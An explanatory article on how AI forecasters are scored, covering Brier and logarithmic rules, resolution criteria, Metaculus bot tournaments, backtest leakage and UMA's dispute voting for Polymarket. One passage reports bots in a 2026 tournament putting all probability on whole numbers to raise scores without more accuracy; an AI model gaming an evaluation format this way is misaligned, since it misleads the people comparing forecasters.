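# Scoring AI forecasters when outcomes are disputed, delayed or tampered with

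## Forecasts, outcomes and scores

An AI forecaster is a computer program, today usually built on a large language model, that assigns probabilities to future events, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes by June or a 5% chance that a company goes bankrupt this year. Researchers and forecasting platforms grade these programs much as they grade human forecasters. They collect probabilities on many questions, record how each question turned out, and compute a score from the distance between forecast and result. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), by November 2026 the best AI systems equalled or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, and general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised ones.

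Determining the outcome also takes work. Somebody has to define what counts as Yes, look up what happened and enter an answer, and a mistake at any of these steps changes the score even though the forecaster's skill is the same.

### One question from writing to scoring

In an invented example, the organiser of a forecasting tournament writes in December 2026, "The River Osk will rise above 4 metres at Marbridge before 1 March 2027." Forecasters call this a question, meaning a statement about the future, with a deadline and written rules, to which a forecaster assigns a probability. The rules, called resolution criteria, define what counts as Yes or No and name the source used to decide the answer. Here the answer is Yes if the national flood agency's website, the resolution source, lists a reading above 4.00 metres at the Marbridge gauge for any moment from 1 January to 28 February 2027,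 and No otherwise.

On 1 January two AI systems submit forecasts. System A gives 0.9 and System B gives 0.6. On 11 February the river reaches 4.12 metres, and the reading appears on the website within the hour. The resolver is the person, panel, vote or program that applies the criteria. Here it is a member of the tournament's staff, who opens the page, compares the reading with the 4.00-metre threshold and enters Yes. That entry is the recorded outcome. The scoring formula judges both forecasts only against that entry, and System A scores better.

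Forecasting platforms and benchmarks use different kinds of resolvers. On Metaculus, an online platform that collects and combines forecasts from thousands of people, only the site's administrators can resolve a question. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, relies mainly on a program that gathers the latest data every night. Many questions on the betting site Polymarket go to UMA, a blockchain protocol in which holders of a digital token vote on disputed cases.

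### The event, the criteria and the recorded outcome

In the story above, the river rose, the website listed the rise, and the staff member entered Yes, so nobody had reason to distinguish the event, the listing and the entry. If the story were slightly different, they might not match.

Suppose a branch jams the gauge on the night of the flood. The river stands at 4.12 metres in the streets of Marbridge, but the highest reading on the website is 3.91. The event happened, but the criteria are not met. A resolver who follows the rules enters No, and a forecaster who judged the weather correctly gets a bad score. Whether this is a fault depends on what the organiser wanted to ask. Metaculus explains in its guidance that some questions are meant to track what a particular body publishes, while others are about what actually happened and use the source as an acceptable approximation. In many cases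 the wording doesn't make clear which the writer intended. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus keep tripping up people who want a plain forecast by "gaming resolution criteria".

Now suppose the gauge works, and the river passes 4 metres only once, at 23:30 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 28 February. The website displays local time, an hour ahead, so the reading carries the date 1 March. The resolver takes it to be too late and enters No. The river rose in time, and under a UTC reading of the deadline the criteria are met, but the recorded outcome is wrong. (The organiser never named a time zone. Metaculus uses UTC where the question text gives none, and it can re-resolve a question after discovering an error.)

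The resolver could also make a different mistake when the gauge jams, by seeing newspaper photographs of flooded streets, ignoring the website and entering Yes. The recorded outcome would then match the event but break the criteria. That answer is better for a reader who cares about floods, but a forecaster who studied the rules and allowed for an unreliable gauge would lose points for doing so.

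### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Evaluators most often use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, and the logarithmic score, which dates from 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two large forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, use the Brier score and the logarithmic score respectively.

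The Brier score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of Yes and o is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible, so lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The two systems would score as follows on the river question.

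| Forecast of Yes | Brier, if Yes | Brier, if No | Logarithmic, if Yes | Logarithmic, if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (System A) | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 0.6 (System B) | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.511 | −0.916 |

Both rules are used mainly because they are strictly proper. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes a game in which a player quotes a probability, Nature reveals the outcome, and the player receives a penalty that depends on both. A rule is proper if quoting an honest belief minimizes the player's expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other quote has a higher expected penalty.

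A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe that the probability of Yes is p and submit q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p. Someone who believes 0.6 and submits 0.6 expects a score of 0.24. Submitting 0.9 to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.33. The inflated forecast also does worse under the logarithmic score, where higher is better, with an expected score of −0.98 compared with −0.67 for the honest forecast.

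Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the correct answer. This rule rewards exaggeration. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who honestly submits 17% averages 0.72 points, while one who submits 5% averages 0.80.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a wrong forecast is at most 1, but the logarithmic score has no lower limit, and a forecaster who puts 0% on something that then happens scores minus infinity. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the logarithmic score by 0.009 if the forecast is right and lowers it by 2.3 if it is wrong. Metaculus therefore restricts forecasts on Yes-or-No questions to the range from 0.1% to 99.9%. If an outcome is recorded wrongly, both formulas score a confident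 correct forecast as a confident mistake, so the choice of score also affects how much harm a resolver's error can do.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best by reporting their honest probability of the recorded outcome, which may differ from their probability of the event itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks the Osk has a 70% chance of passing 4 metres and that, if it does, the gauge has a 5% chance of missing it. Their best forecast is 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67.

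Published leaderboards often rescale these scores. Metaculus converts the logarithmic score into a Baseline score and a Peer score. On the Baseline score, a 50% forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as running from 0% (maximally wrong) through 50% (an uninformed guess) to 100% (perfect). The index adjusts for question difficulty, because a raw Brier score of 0.10 may be poor on easy questions and excellent on hard ones.

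### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, the evaluator asks about future events and fixes the forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard. The answers cannot yet appear on any web page or in any training data, so a good score cannot come from memory.

Live benchmarks take a long time to produce scores. In the original design of ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues released 1,000 questions every second Sunday and gave AI systems 24 hours to answer. For questions generated from public datasets, they checked the outcomes at intervals from one week to ten years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the main leaderboard lists a new system only 50 days after it submits forecasts, although a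 preliminary ranking usually appears after about ten. Developers have to wait days or weeks to learn whether each small change helped, which *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the main constraint on live benchmarks. For the human comparison, the Institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, in 2024, and it warns that the statistical extrapolation it now relies on grows less reliable over time.

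A backtest avoids the wait for outcomes. The evaluator picks a past date, called the as-of date, tries to limit the model to information available then, and asks it about later events whose outcomes are now known. The scores are ready the same day, and the evaluator can repeat the test on every new version of a model.

Scores on past questions are harder to trust because the limit on what the model can know is hard to enforce. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) identify two ways the answer can leak. A model with a search tool can find reports written after the event, and a newer model may have been trained on them. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) repeated searches for 60 questions after settlement, with filters set to exclude later pages. One search service still returned results that all but gave away the outcome for 92% of the questions.

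Several groups have built tests that fall between backtests and live forecasting. Tao and colleagues recorded what four search services returned for 150 open questions, every two days from 14 September 2026, and let models read the stored results once the outcomes were in. This keeps search results from leaking the outcomes, but a model still qualifies only if its developer released it before the questions opened, and anyone who wants to try a different way of searching has to start a new live collection. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists the agreement between backtest scores and live performance as unknown, and *FinForesight* (2026) describes it as unclear across financial tasks.

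### Prediction markets as forecasters

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. Suppose a contract on the river question pays $1 if the outcome is Yes and nothing if it is No, and trades at 62 cents. A trader who puts the chance of Yes at 75% expects to make 13 cents per contract by buying, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts it at 50% expects to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. The price settles where these pressures balance, so observers read 62 cents as a 62% forecast that pools what the traders know. Trading fees, light trading and the gap between buying and selling prices make this reading approximate. Because the contract pays on the recorded outcome, the price also includes the traders' guesses about how the resolver will behave.

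Evaluators like market prices because they provide a human forecast made on a known date. Ye and colleagues compare each model's backtested probability with Polymarket's price at the same as-of date. Tao and colleagues found that the market outperformed every model they tested. Its final prices before each event had a Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.217 for the best model released before the questions opened. Metaculus produces a comparable number without trading by asking people for probabilities and taking the median, with more weight on recent forecasts.

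### Ambiguity, delay, tampering and prior knowledge

Even the simple river question can run into four kinds of trouble. Marbridge may have two gauges, one on each side of a weir, with readings of 4.12 and 3.95. The criteria would then be ambiguous, and the organiser might have to annul the question, so that no forecast on it counts. The agency may not publish checked readings until September, which would delay the score by half a year. Someone with money on Yes may lift the gauge's float by hand, or break into the website and alter the figure. And if an evaluator uses the question in a backtest in 2028, the model's training data may include the local newspaper's report of the flood.

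Each of these may affect only a few questions in a hundred. Of the 150 questions that Tao and colleagues collected, the platforms cancelled one and had not settled five others when the paper came out. A few questions matter more now that the leading forecasters' scores are close. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best AI systems on Metaculus trailed a team of professional human forecasters by 20 points per question, on a scale where zero means equal performance. In spring 2026, over 99 questions, Metaculus put the deficit at 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer season, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

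If the true answer to the river question is Yes and the resolver enters No, System A's Brier score rises from 0.01 to 0.81 and System B's from 0.16 to 0.36. A goes from 0.15 ahead to 0.45 behind, a swing of 0.60. Over the 144 questions that Tao and colleagues scored, that would change the gap between the two systems' average scores by about 0.004. The top three models in their main comparison scored 0.217, 0.218 and 0.220, so a single wrong entry of this kind could have changed their order.

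The differences among those three were not statistically significant, so their order meant little and a careful evaluator would report a tie. But tournaments still rank their entrants and pay prizes (the spring contest at Metaculus had a pool of $50,000), and wrong entries can affect larger differences too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* measured an improvement from 0.117 to 0.102 between a model released in October 2024 and one it ran in October 2025. Four wrong entries among 144 questions would shift a comparison by slightly more than that improvement if they all happened to favour the same system.

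## Writing questions and settling them in tournaments

Organisers of human forecasting tournaments developed methods for writing and settling questions before AI systems took part, and organisers of AI tournaments have largely kept those methods. Metaculus publishes a long account of its practice, including questions it had to throw out and why.

### What the writer has to settle in advance

Metaculus wants readers of a question to agree, both before and after the event, on whether a given outcome counts. So the question writer has to settle several things before anyone forecasts.

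A question needs to specify its source, and naming a website is often not enough. Metaculus once asked for the Google Trends index of Substack, a newsletter platform, at the end of 2022, but did not specify a date range. Google calculates the index relative to the range the user selects, so the same site gives different values for the same month. Reputable sources also disagree with each other. For 2021, the Global Study on Homicide estimated 5.8 homicides per 100,000 people, while the website Our World in Data reported 5.0.

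A question's deadline needs a time as well as a date. Metaculus asks writers to use "before" instead of "by" where they can, because "by 30 June" leaves it unclear whether 30 June counts. "Before 30 June" means before 00:00 UTC on that day, unless the writer names another time zone.

Sources can also disappear. A question about the average cost of a ransomware kit (software that criminals buy to lock a victim's files and demand payment) depended on a Microsoft report. That year Microsoft left the figure out, and the staff could not find an alternative. If the writer has given no instructions, Metaculus tries to replace a source that has closed or is plainly wrong with a functional equivalent, and may annul the question. If a source changes its method slightly, the staff use the new number. If the change is large, they look for a figure calculated the old way or a similar source, and annul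 the question if they find neither. A writer who wants something else has to say so in the criteria, for example by stating that the question tracks what one agency publishes even if its numbers look wrong.

Edge cases are harder because the writer has to imagine them. Metaculus asked when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, but researchers define ignition differently depending on their method and which energy they count as input. It asked whether Russia would order a general mobilisation before 2023, but the criteria did not properly cover the partial mobilisation that Russia ordered. It also asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news-feed recommendations before 2026, then discovered that Facebook already had one.

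Question writers can easily forget that the resolver also needs a practical way to establish a No. Metaculus asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A credible news report of such a loss would have justified a Yes. But journalists rarely cover prediction markets, so the absence of a report was weak evidence that no such loss had occurred, and establishing a No would have taken an unreasonable amount of research. The staff annulled the question, and they argue that questions with this problem should be annulled even when the event has clearly happened.

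This odd-sounding policy keeps forecasters from learning to submit dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a reported loss at 10% and expects the staff to enter Yes if a report appears and to annul the question if none does. The forecast then counts only when the answer is Yes, so the expected Brier penalty for submitting q is 0.1 × (1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 1. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.081, while a dishonest forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of zero. The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule, but the way the staff settle the question has removed the incentive to be honest.

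The writer also has to decide when forecasting stops. If a question stays open until December and the event happens in August, anyone who sees the news that morning can move to 99% and gain points for reading it quickly. Metaculus then retroactively moves the closing time to an earlier point, when the answer was still uncertain. Writers sometimes want to plan in advance to close the question just before the event, whenever it happens. Metaculus allows this for a rocket launch, because the launch date gives little information about whether the rocket will work. It forbids this for an early election, because the governing party usually picks a date that suits it, so the timing is evidence about the result.

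AI entrants have exposed another weakness in the format of numerical questions. One question in the spring 2026 bot tournament was about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, and Metaculus initially accepted forecasts spread over a continuous range. Some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, this raised their scores without making the forecasts more accurate, and humans drawing curves on a screen could not easily copy it. The staff converted such questions to a format that allows only whole numbers.

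### Repairing one question

Astral Codex Ten is a blog that runs a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus. Its post *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* rejects "Will Congress do a good job?" because the question has no objective answer. According to the post, "Will Congress' approval rating be above 40% on December 1, 2026?" is much better, and a version that also names a source is better still.

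Suppose a writer adapts that improved version for the following year and asks, "Will Congress's approval rating be above 40% on 1 December 2027, according to PollBoard?" PollBoard is an invented website that averages opinion polls. The resolver would have no instructions in several quite likely situations, though most readers would find nothing wrong with the wording.

| What might happen | What the writer adds |
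|---|---|
| PollBoard has one average for all polls and another for high-quality polls | The "approve" figure in the all-polls average |
| The figure is 39.8% in the morning and 40.3% in the evening | The figure on display at 12:00 UTC |
| The figure is exactly 40.0% | 40.0% counts as No |
| PollBoard adds late polls a week afterwards and recalculates | Later revisions do not count |
| PollBoard starts reporting the House and Senate separately | The mean of the two figures |
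| PollBoard changes how it weights polls | The method in use on the day |
| PollBoard is offline or has closed | A second polling average, then individual polls, then annulment |

With these additions, the criteria might read as follows.

> The question resolves Yes if the "approve" figure for Congress in PollBoard's all-polls average, displayed at 12:00 UTC on 1 December 2027, is above 40.0%, and No if it is 40.0% or lower. The organiser will use whatever method PollBoard is using on that date and will ignore later revisions. If PollBoard reports the House and Senate separately, the organiser will use the mean of the two figures. If PollBoard displays no figure at that time, the organiser will use the all-polls average on SurveyMean at the same time. If SurveyMean has none either, the organiser will use the mean of the last three national polls published before that time. If pollsters have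 published fewer than three since 1 October, the organiser will annul the question.

This question is dull and still incomplete, since the writer hasn't defined "national poll". But in nearly every case a stranger could settle it in a few minutes, as easily for No as for Yes, and a forecaster can work out beforehand how the stranger will settle it.

### Who decides

Any Metaculus user can propose a question. Moderators select proposals and can edit them until forecasting begins. After that, only the administrators, who also record the outcomes, can change the text. In tournaments with prizes, Metaculus (2025) reserves the final decision to itself "at its sole discretion". Forecasters who disagree can tag the administrators in a comment. If nobody complained about unclear criteria while a question was open, the staff apply a higher standard of evidence to such complaints after it closes.

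Metaculus uses a Resolution Council for questions that could be among the most important 1% on the site. The council is a person or group, named in the resolution criteria, with authority to choose the outcome that best fits the question. Metaculus may replace a member who is unavailable. A council helps most with developments that the question writer cannot define precisely years ahead. But forecasters then have to predict the judgment of particular people as well as the event, and someone has to recruit the members and keep them available.

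The 20/20 Insight Prediction Contest brought in outsiders only for contested cases. Its administrators promised to consult at least three independent people who knew neither the organisers' hypotheses nor the participants' identities. This protects against a resolver who wants a particular forecaster to win, which matters if the organiser of an AI benchmark has also built one of the entrants.

### Ambiguous and Annulled

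When an administrator cannot fairly enter an answer, Metaculus labels the question "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. Metaculus introduced the Annulled label in April 2023, so many older questions with faulty wording are labeled Ambiguous.

One question asked whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv before 31 December 2022, and its criteria required at least 100 soldiers. Some had clearly entered in February, probably more than 100, but the staff found no evidence firm enough to settle the number. Waiting for a clearer case later in the year would have given every forecaster a reason to predict Yes, because the question could only have resolved as Yes or Ambiguous. The staff therefore resolved it as Ambiguous.

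Metaculus annuls some questions by design. It runs pairs of conditional questions, such as "If it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" and "If it does not rain today, will it rain tomorrow?" Once today's weather is known, the site automatically annuls the question whose condition was false.

Under either label, nobody receives a score for the question. Metaculus compares two forecasters with a head-to-head score, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the recorded outcome. On the river question, System A forecast 0.9 and System B forecast 0.6. A gains 41 points on B if the recorded outcome is Yes, loses 139 if it is No, and gets 0 if the organiser annuls the question. So annulment saves A more points if it was wrong than it takes away if it was right.

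A question can also become hard to settle because its terms allow several comparisons. In April 2021 Metaculus (2021) opened "When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?", with a closing date at the end of 2299. The title leaves open which humans and which AI program count, so the criteria must specify them. The choice made a difference in spring 2026, when nine of the ten professional forecasters Metaculus had recruited outscored every individual bot, but a team of the ten best bots finished within the margin of error of the professionals' team.

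Evaluators who borrow questions from a prediction market cannot rewrite them, but they can exclude doubtful ones. For *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), Gu, Kagan and colleagues ran an AI agent with real money for a month on Kalshi, an American prediction market. They excluded a market on which AI model was the best, because plausible leaderboards can disagree on the same day. It is safest to make such exclusions before seeing the outcome or anyone's forecast, because an evaluator who waits may be tempted, perhaps without noticing, to find fault with questions that a favoured system got wrong. Dropping questions can also bias a comparison when the dropped ones differ from the rest.

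### Changing the question or the answer

Forecasters sometimes discover a flaw in a question that is still open. Metaculus may then publish a clarification, but this can hurt people who forecast under a different reading. Staff are therefore most willing to clarify a question either soon after it opens, because forecasters can then update with little loss, or when its criteria contradict each other. If a late clarification would substantially change the question's meaning, they often annul the question.

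The staff can also correct a recorded outcome that was wrong given the information available at the time, and some questions are written to allow a later revision. For example, an election question can resolve on the early results to give forecasters quick feedback, and its outcome can then be changed in the rare case that the final count differs.

Under Metaculus's competition rules (2025), changing an outcome after the winners have been announced does not normally alter placements or payments, though Metaculus reserves the right to offer extra money. This lets organisers pay prizes on time. However, the official ranking can then differ from the one the corrected outcomes would give, so researchers who reuse the data should recalculate the scores.

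### How the bot tournaments settle questions

Metaculus began its tournaments for AI forecasters in July 2024. According to *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, it planned to release five to ten yes-or-no questions a day, keep each open for 24 hours and score only the forecast standing at the close. The series is now part of the FutureEval benchmark and also has numerical and multiple-choice questions, but it still scores one forecast per question.

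In spring 2026, Metaculus released a question every two hours and closed it 90 minutes later. The rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* required bots to forecast without human help and post a comment explaining their reasoning. Human contests often work differently. In the RAND policy challenge, for example, Metaculus (2025) averaged each person's score over the life of the question and encouraged people to update. The short window suits AI testing because few events happen within 90 minutes, so a bot gains little from checking the news more often than its rivals. However, the tournament therefore does not measure how well a bot revises its forecasts.

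The bots are compared with a team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The professionals answered 100 of the questions, had three days for each, and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots could not see those forecasts and answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days, so a bot may have had slightly fresher news than a professional who finished on the first day.

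Metaculus chose its team of ten bots by their results on the other 227 questions, to avoid picking bots that had merely been lucky on the shared ones. It then took the median forecast of the bot team and of the professional team on each Yes-or-No question. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in every round with a professional team up to that spring. A negative score means the professionals did better.

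| Round | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The 2024 and 2025 rounds show no steady improvement, and they tested systems that newer models have since overtaken. In the latest round, in summer 2026, the gap between bots and professionals was 0.26 points. In spring the professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were 3.47 points ahead on numerical questions and 2.51 behind on yes-or-no questions, though Metaculus warns that these groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

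On this scale, one wrong resolution can change the bots' average by more than the whole spring gap. For example, the bot team might give Yes a probability of 0.9 and the professionals 0.6 on one of the 99 scored questions, where the right answer is Yes. If a resolver enters No, the bots' average is 1.8 points lower than it would be with the correct answer. If the resolver annuls the question, it is 0.4 points lower.

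Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring tournament, or 9%, and left them out of every score. The professionals' 100 questions lost one, while the 227 questions that only bots answered lost 29, or 13%. Metaculus says it drew the professionals' questions at random from each week's list, with some constraints on scheduling, but chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 5,000 draws. The ten professionals, who discussed each question for three days, may have noticed bad wording in time for the staff to fix it. The staff may also have taken more care over questions they knew the professionals would see. Under either explanation, the professionals' questions received unusual attention, so an evaluator without a professional panel should expect to lose more than 1% of its questions. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus annulled four of the professionals'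 100 questions and dropped three others, leaving 93.

Metaculus (2026) announced 300 to 500 questions for the summer round. It also runs MiniBench, a series of two-week contests of about 60 questions in which software writes and settles every question. MiniBench gives developers faster feedback, but Metaculus expects it to be slightly noisier.

### The wording or the intent

Even a carefully written question can end with its wording supporting one answer and its obvious purpose supporting another. One contest included a Metaculus question on whether Democrats would win a majority in the US Senate. The Senate ended up tied, and Democrats controlled it through the vice president's casting vote. Most people would call that a Democratic majority, but the criteria required 51 seats, and the administrators followed them.

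The original Good Judgment competition, which tested ordinary people's forecasts of world events, asked whether there would be a violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea. The organisers had military aggression in mind, but the criteria counted any fatal incident between countries. A Chinese fisherman then stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer, which settled the question. Barb Mellers, one of the researchers behind the competition, said the result reflected how difficult life is to predict.

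In *Systematizing Epistemics*, Manheim argues that forecasting platforms rely too much on the wording of questions, and he draws a comparison with accounting. American accounting standards use detailed rules, which clever companies find ways around until someone writes more rules. International standards rely more on general principles, such as giving an accurate picture of a company's finances, and trust accountants to apply them. Rules make results predictable and limit the damage a dishonest decision-maker can do, but principles work better in situations that nobody foresaw.

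Manheim adds that forecasters want to know exactly how they will be graded, while the people who read the forecasts want to learn about the world and have little use for a number that depends on a quirk of the criteria. For example, a forecast of COVID-19 cases may turn into a forecast of how quickly a government rolls out tests. Manheim recommends that the writer state the question's purpose and name the decision-maker in advance, and that the decision-maker use that purpose when the text is unclear.

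A commenter on the essay doubted that this would improve much, since most of Manheim's principles, such as specifying the criteria and the scoring in advance, amount to writing better rules. The commenter added that an adaptive approach is hard to run once the forecasters are more than a small group of like-minded people, because wording that seems clear to one reader seems vague to another. They had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after the site, in their view, changed the criteria of its US election market. Manheim conceded part of this, replying that intent should decide the answer only where the wording is ambiguous.

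On the Senate question, a forecaster who understood the election perfectly could still score worse for not knowing which rule the resolver would follow. Suppose the forecaster put a 40% chance on Democrats winning at least 51 seats and a 20% chance on a tie that left them in control. The best forecast is 0.4 if the resolver follows the question's wording and 0.6 if the resolver follows its intent. The extra Brier penalty is, on average, the square of the distance from the best forecast, so guessing the wrong rule adds 0.04, while forecasting 0.5 adds 0.01 under either rule.

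This makes the wording the better default for grading AI systems. The score is meant to compare forecasters, and the comparison is fair only if they were all predicting the same thing. Manheim's position after the exchange is compatible with this, and so is most of what Metaculus does. Its staff follow the written criteria wherever they can and disregard a question's background text. They depart from the criteria mainly when a source fails, and then look for a substitute that measures the same thing.

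Manheim warns that a clause such as "if the source closes, use the last value it published" can remove all ambiguity and still make the question worse. With that clause in the PollBoard question, if the site closed in March, its last value would settle a question about December. Forecasters would have to predict whether the site would stay open as well as public opinion. The second polling average takes more work to specify, but it keeps the question about Congress.

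A reader of Manheim's work on resolving forecasts suggested a different approach. The organiser would write a batch of questions that differ slightly in wording and grade each one strictly as written. Occasionally two of them would resolve differently. Forecasters who had studied the wording could get both right, while those who had treated the questions as the same would get one wrong. Suppose an organiser asks about the Osk in three ways, and the outcomes are Yes, Yes and No. A system that submits 0.9 each time averages a Brier score of 0.277. One that notices the unusual condition in the third version and submits 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.037.

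The objection at the time was cost. If a couple of dozen people each spend half an hour a week updating one forecast, their time is worth thousands of dollars a week, and each extra version multiplies that cost. The objection is much weaker for AI systems, which can answer three versions for little more than the price of one.

However, the evaluator cannot treat the versions as independent evidence. Three questions about one river measure a system's skill little better than one does, and a lucky guess about the weather would count three times. Metaculus already gives some questions in its bot tournaments a lower weight because their outcomes are likely to move together. When it recalculated the spring results without the weights, the top ten bots were the same, but eighth and tenth place were reversed.

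## How a decentralized oracle decides a disputed outcome

Metaculus staff apply each question's criteria and enter the answer. Polymarket had opened more than 185,000 questions by the end of November 2025, and for most of them it relies on outsiders who risk their own money on an answer. They use UMA's optimistic oracle, a system that accepts a claim unless someone posts a bond to challenge it within a set time. Evaluators who test AI forecasters on Polymarket's questions usually adopt the outcomes this system records, including its mistakes.

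### Proposals and disputes

Every Polymarket question, or market, has written rules that decide the outcome, even if the title suggests something else. When Polymarket opens a market, a program on the blockchain normally sends UMA a request for the answer. The request stays inactive until an answer is possible.

Once the answer seems clear, someone proposes it and posts a bond, typically $750 according to Polymarket. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the recorded outcome, the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward, and each winning contract pays $1.

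When someone first disputes a proposed outcome, the program drops the request and opens a replacement, which starts a new round with a new proposal and another two-hour window. If nobody disputes the new proposal, it becomes the outcome, so a careless or premature proposal can be corrected within hours. If someone disputes that one too, the holders of UMA's token vote on the answer. Polymarket expects this longer route to take four to six days.

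The token holders also vote on the request that the program dropped. According to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of UMA's newest contract for Polymarket, that vote only decides who gets the dropped request's bonds, and the market follows the latest replacement request. An evaluator who looks up a disputed market in UMA's voting history may therefore find a vote that had no effect on the outcome.

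Under the bond rules in Polymarket's *Resolution*, the winner of a dispute gets their own bond back plus half of the loser's. With $750 bonds, a disputer gains $375 if the voters agree and loses $750 if they don't. Based on the bonds alone, disputing is profitable on average only when the chance of winning is above two-thirds. But a trader who holds 20,000 Yes contracts has up to $20,000 at stake, and may find it worth disputing a No even when the chance of winning is much lower.

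Polymarket says anyone can propose an answer, but UMA's system can be stricter. In August 2025 UMA moved to limit proposals on Polymarket questions to approved parties. According to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, some critics saw this as a step toward centralisation, and others argued that clearer market rules would do more to prevent disputes. Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed Polymarket's record on the blockchain in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, but could not establish whether UMA had enforced the approved list on any particular request.

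### The token vote

Before the vote, anyone can argue and post evidence for 24 to 48 hours on UMA's Discord chat server. To vote, token holders must stake their tokens, which means locking them in UMA's contract. UMA weights each vote by the number of tokens staked. Voters have 24 hours to submit encrypted answers and another 24 hours to reveal them.

The encryption stops voters from copying each other's votes. UMA wants each voter to look for a Schelling point, the answer that people who cannot confer expect one another to choose. It hopes this will be the true answer. But UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* directs voters to public channels where people have already argued the case, so a large holder can make their view known before anyone votes.

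Stakers who miss a vote or vote against the winning answer lose 0.1% of their stake, which UMA shares among those who chose the winning answer. If holders have staked 30 million tokens, and the owners of 9 million vote against the winner or not at all, they lose 9,000 tokens in total, and the owners of the other 21 million each gain about 0.04%. UMA chose the rate so that someone who staked but never voted would lose about as much as they earned from staking.

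UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the rules adopted when UMA rebuilt its voting system in 2023. A result stands only if at least 5 million tokens are voted and at least 65% of all staked tokens back the same answer. Because the 65% applies to all staked tokens, abstentions make it harder to reach. If 80% of staked tokens are voted, about 81% of those must back the same answer. A vote that falls short moves to the next round, and after four such failures voters can let the request be deleted.

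Voters can answer Yes, No, 50-50 or too early. The 50-50 answer is for rare cases where neither outcome applies, and each contract then pays 50 cents. "Too early" leaves the market open, and someone has to propose an answer again later. None of these answers cancels the market the way Metaculus annuls a question. An evaluator whose scoring code expects a 1 or a 0 therefore needs a rule for 50-50 results.

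Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, counted the answers in 3,323 UMA votes submitted before June 2026. Voters chose "too early" in 54% of them, Yes in 25%, No in 19% and "unknown" in 2%. Liu and colleagues treat the "too early" disputes, which were about whether the question could be answered yet, as ordinary mistakes that give no sign of manipulation.

### Changes since mid-2026

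UMA's newest contract, which OpenZeppelin reviewed in July 2026, moves several decisions to named operators. The UMA team's software opens each request and sets the bond size and the length of the challenge window. A designated resolver must settle every request, including undisputed ones. If a request gets stuck, Polymarket's administrator or arbitrator can enter an outcome directly.

The contract also sets no time limit for resolving a market, so a market can stay unresolved indefinitely if the answer keeps coming back as "too early" or the resolver fails to act. OpenZeppelin notes that UMA considered a way to recover the reward money locked in unresolved requests but decided not to build it for now.

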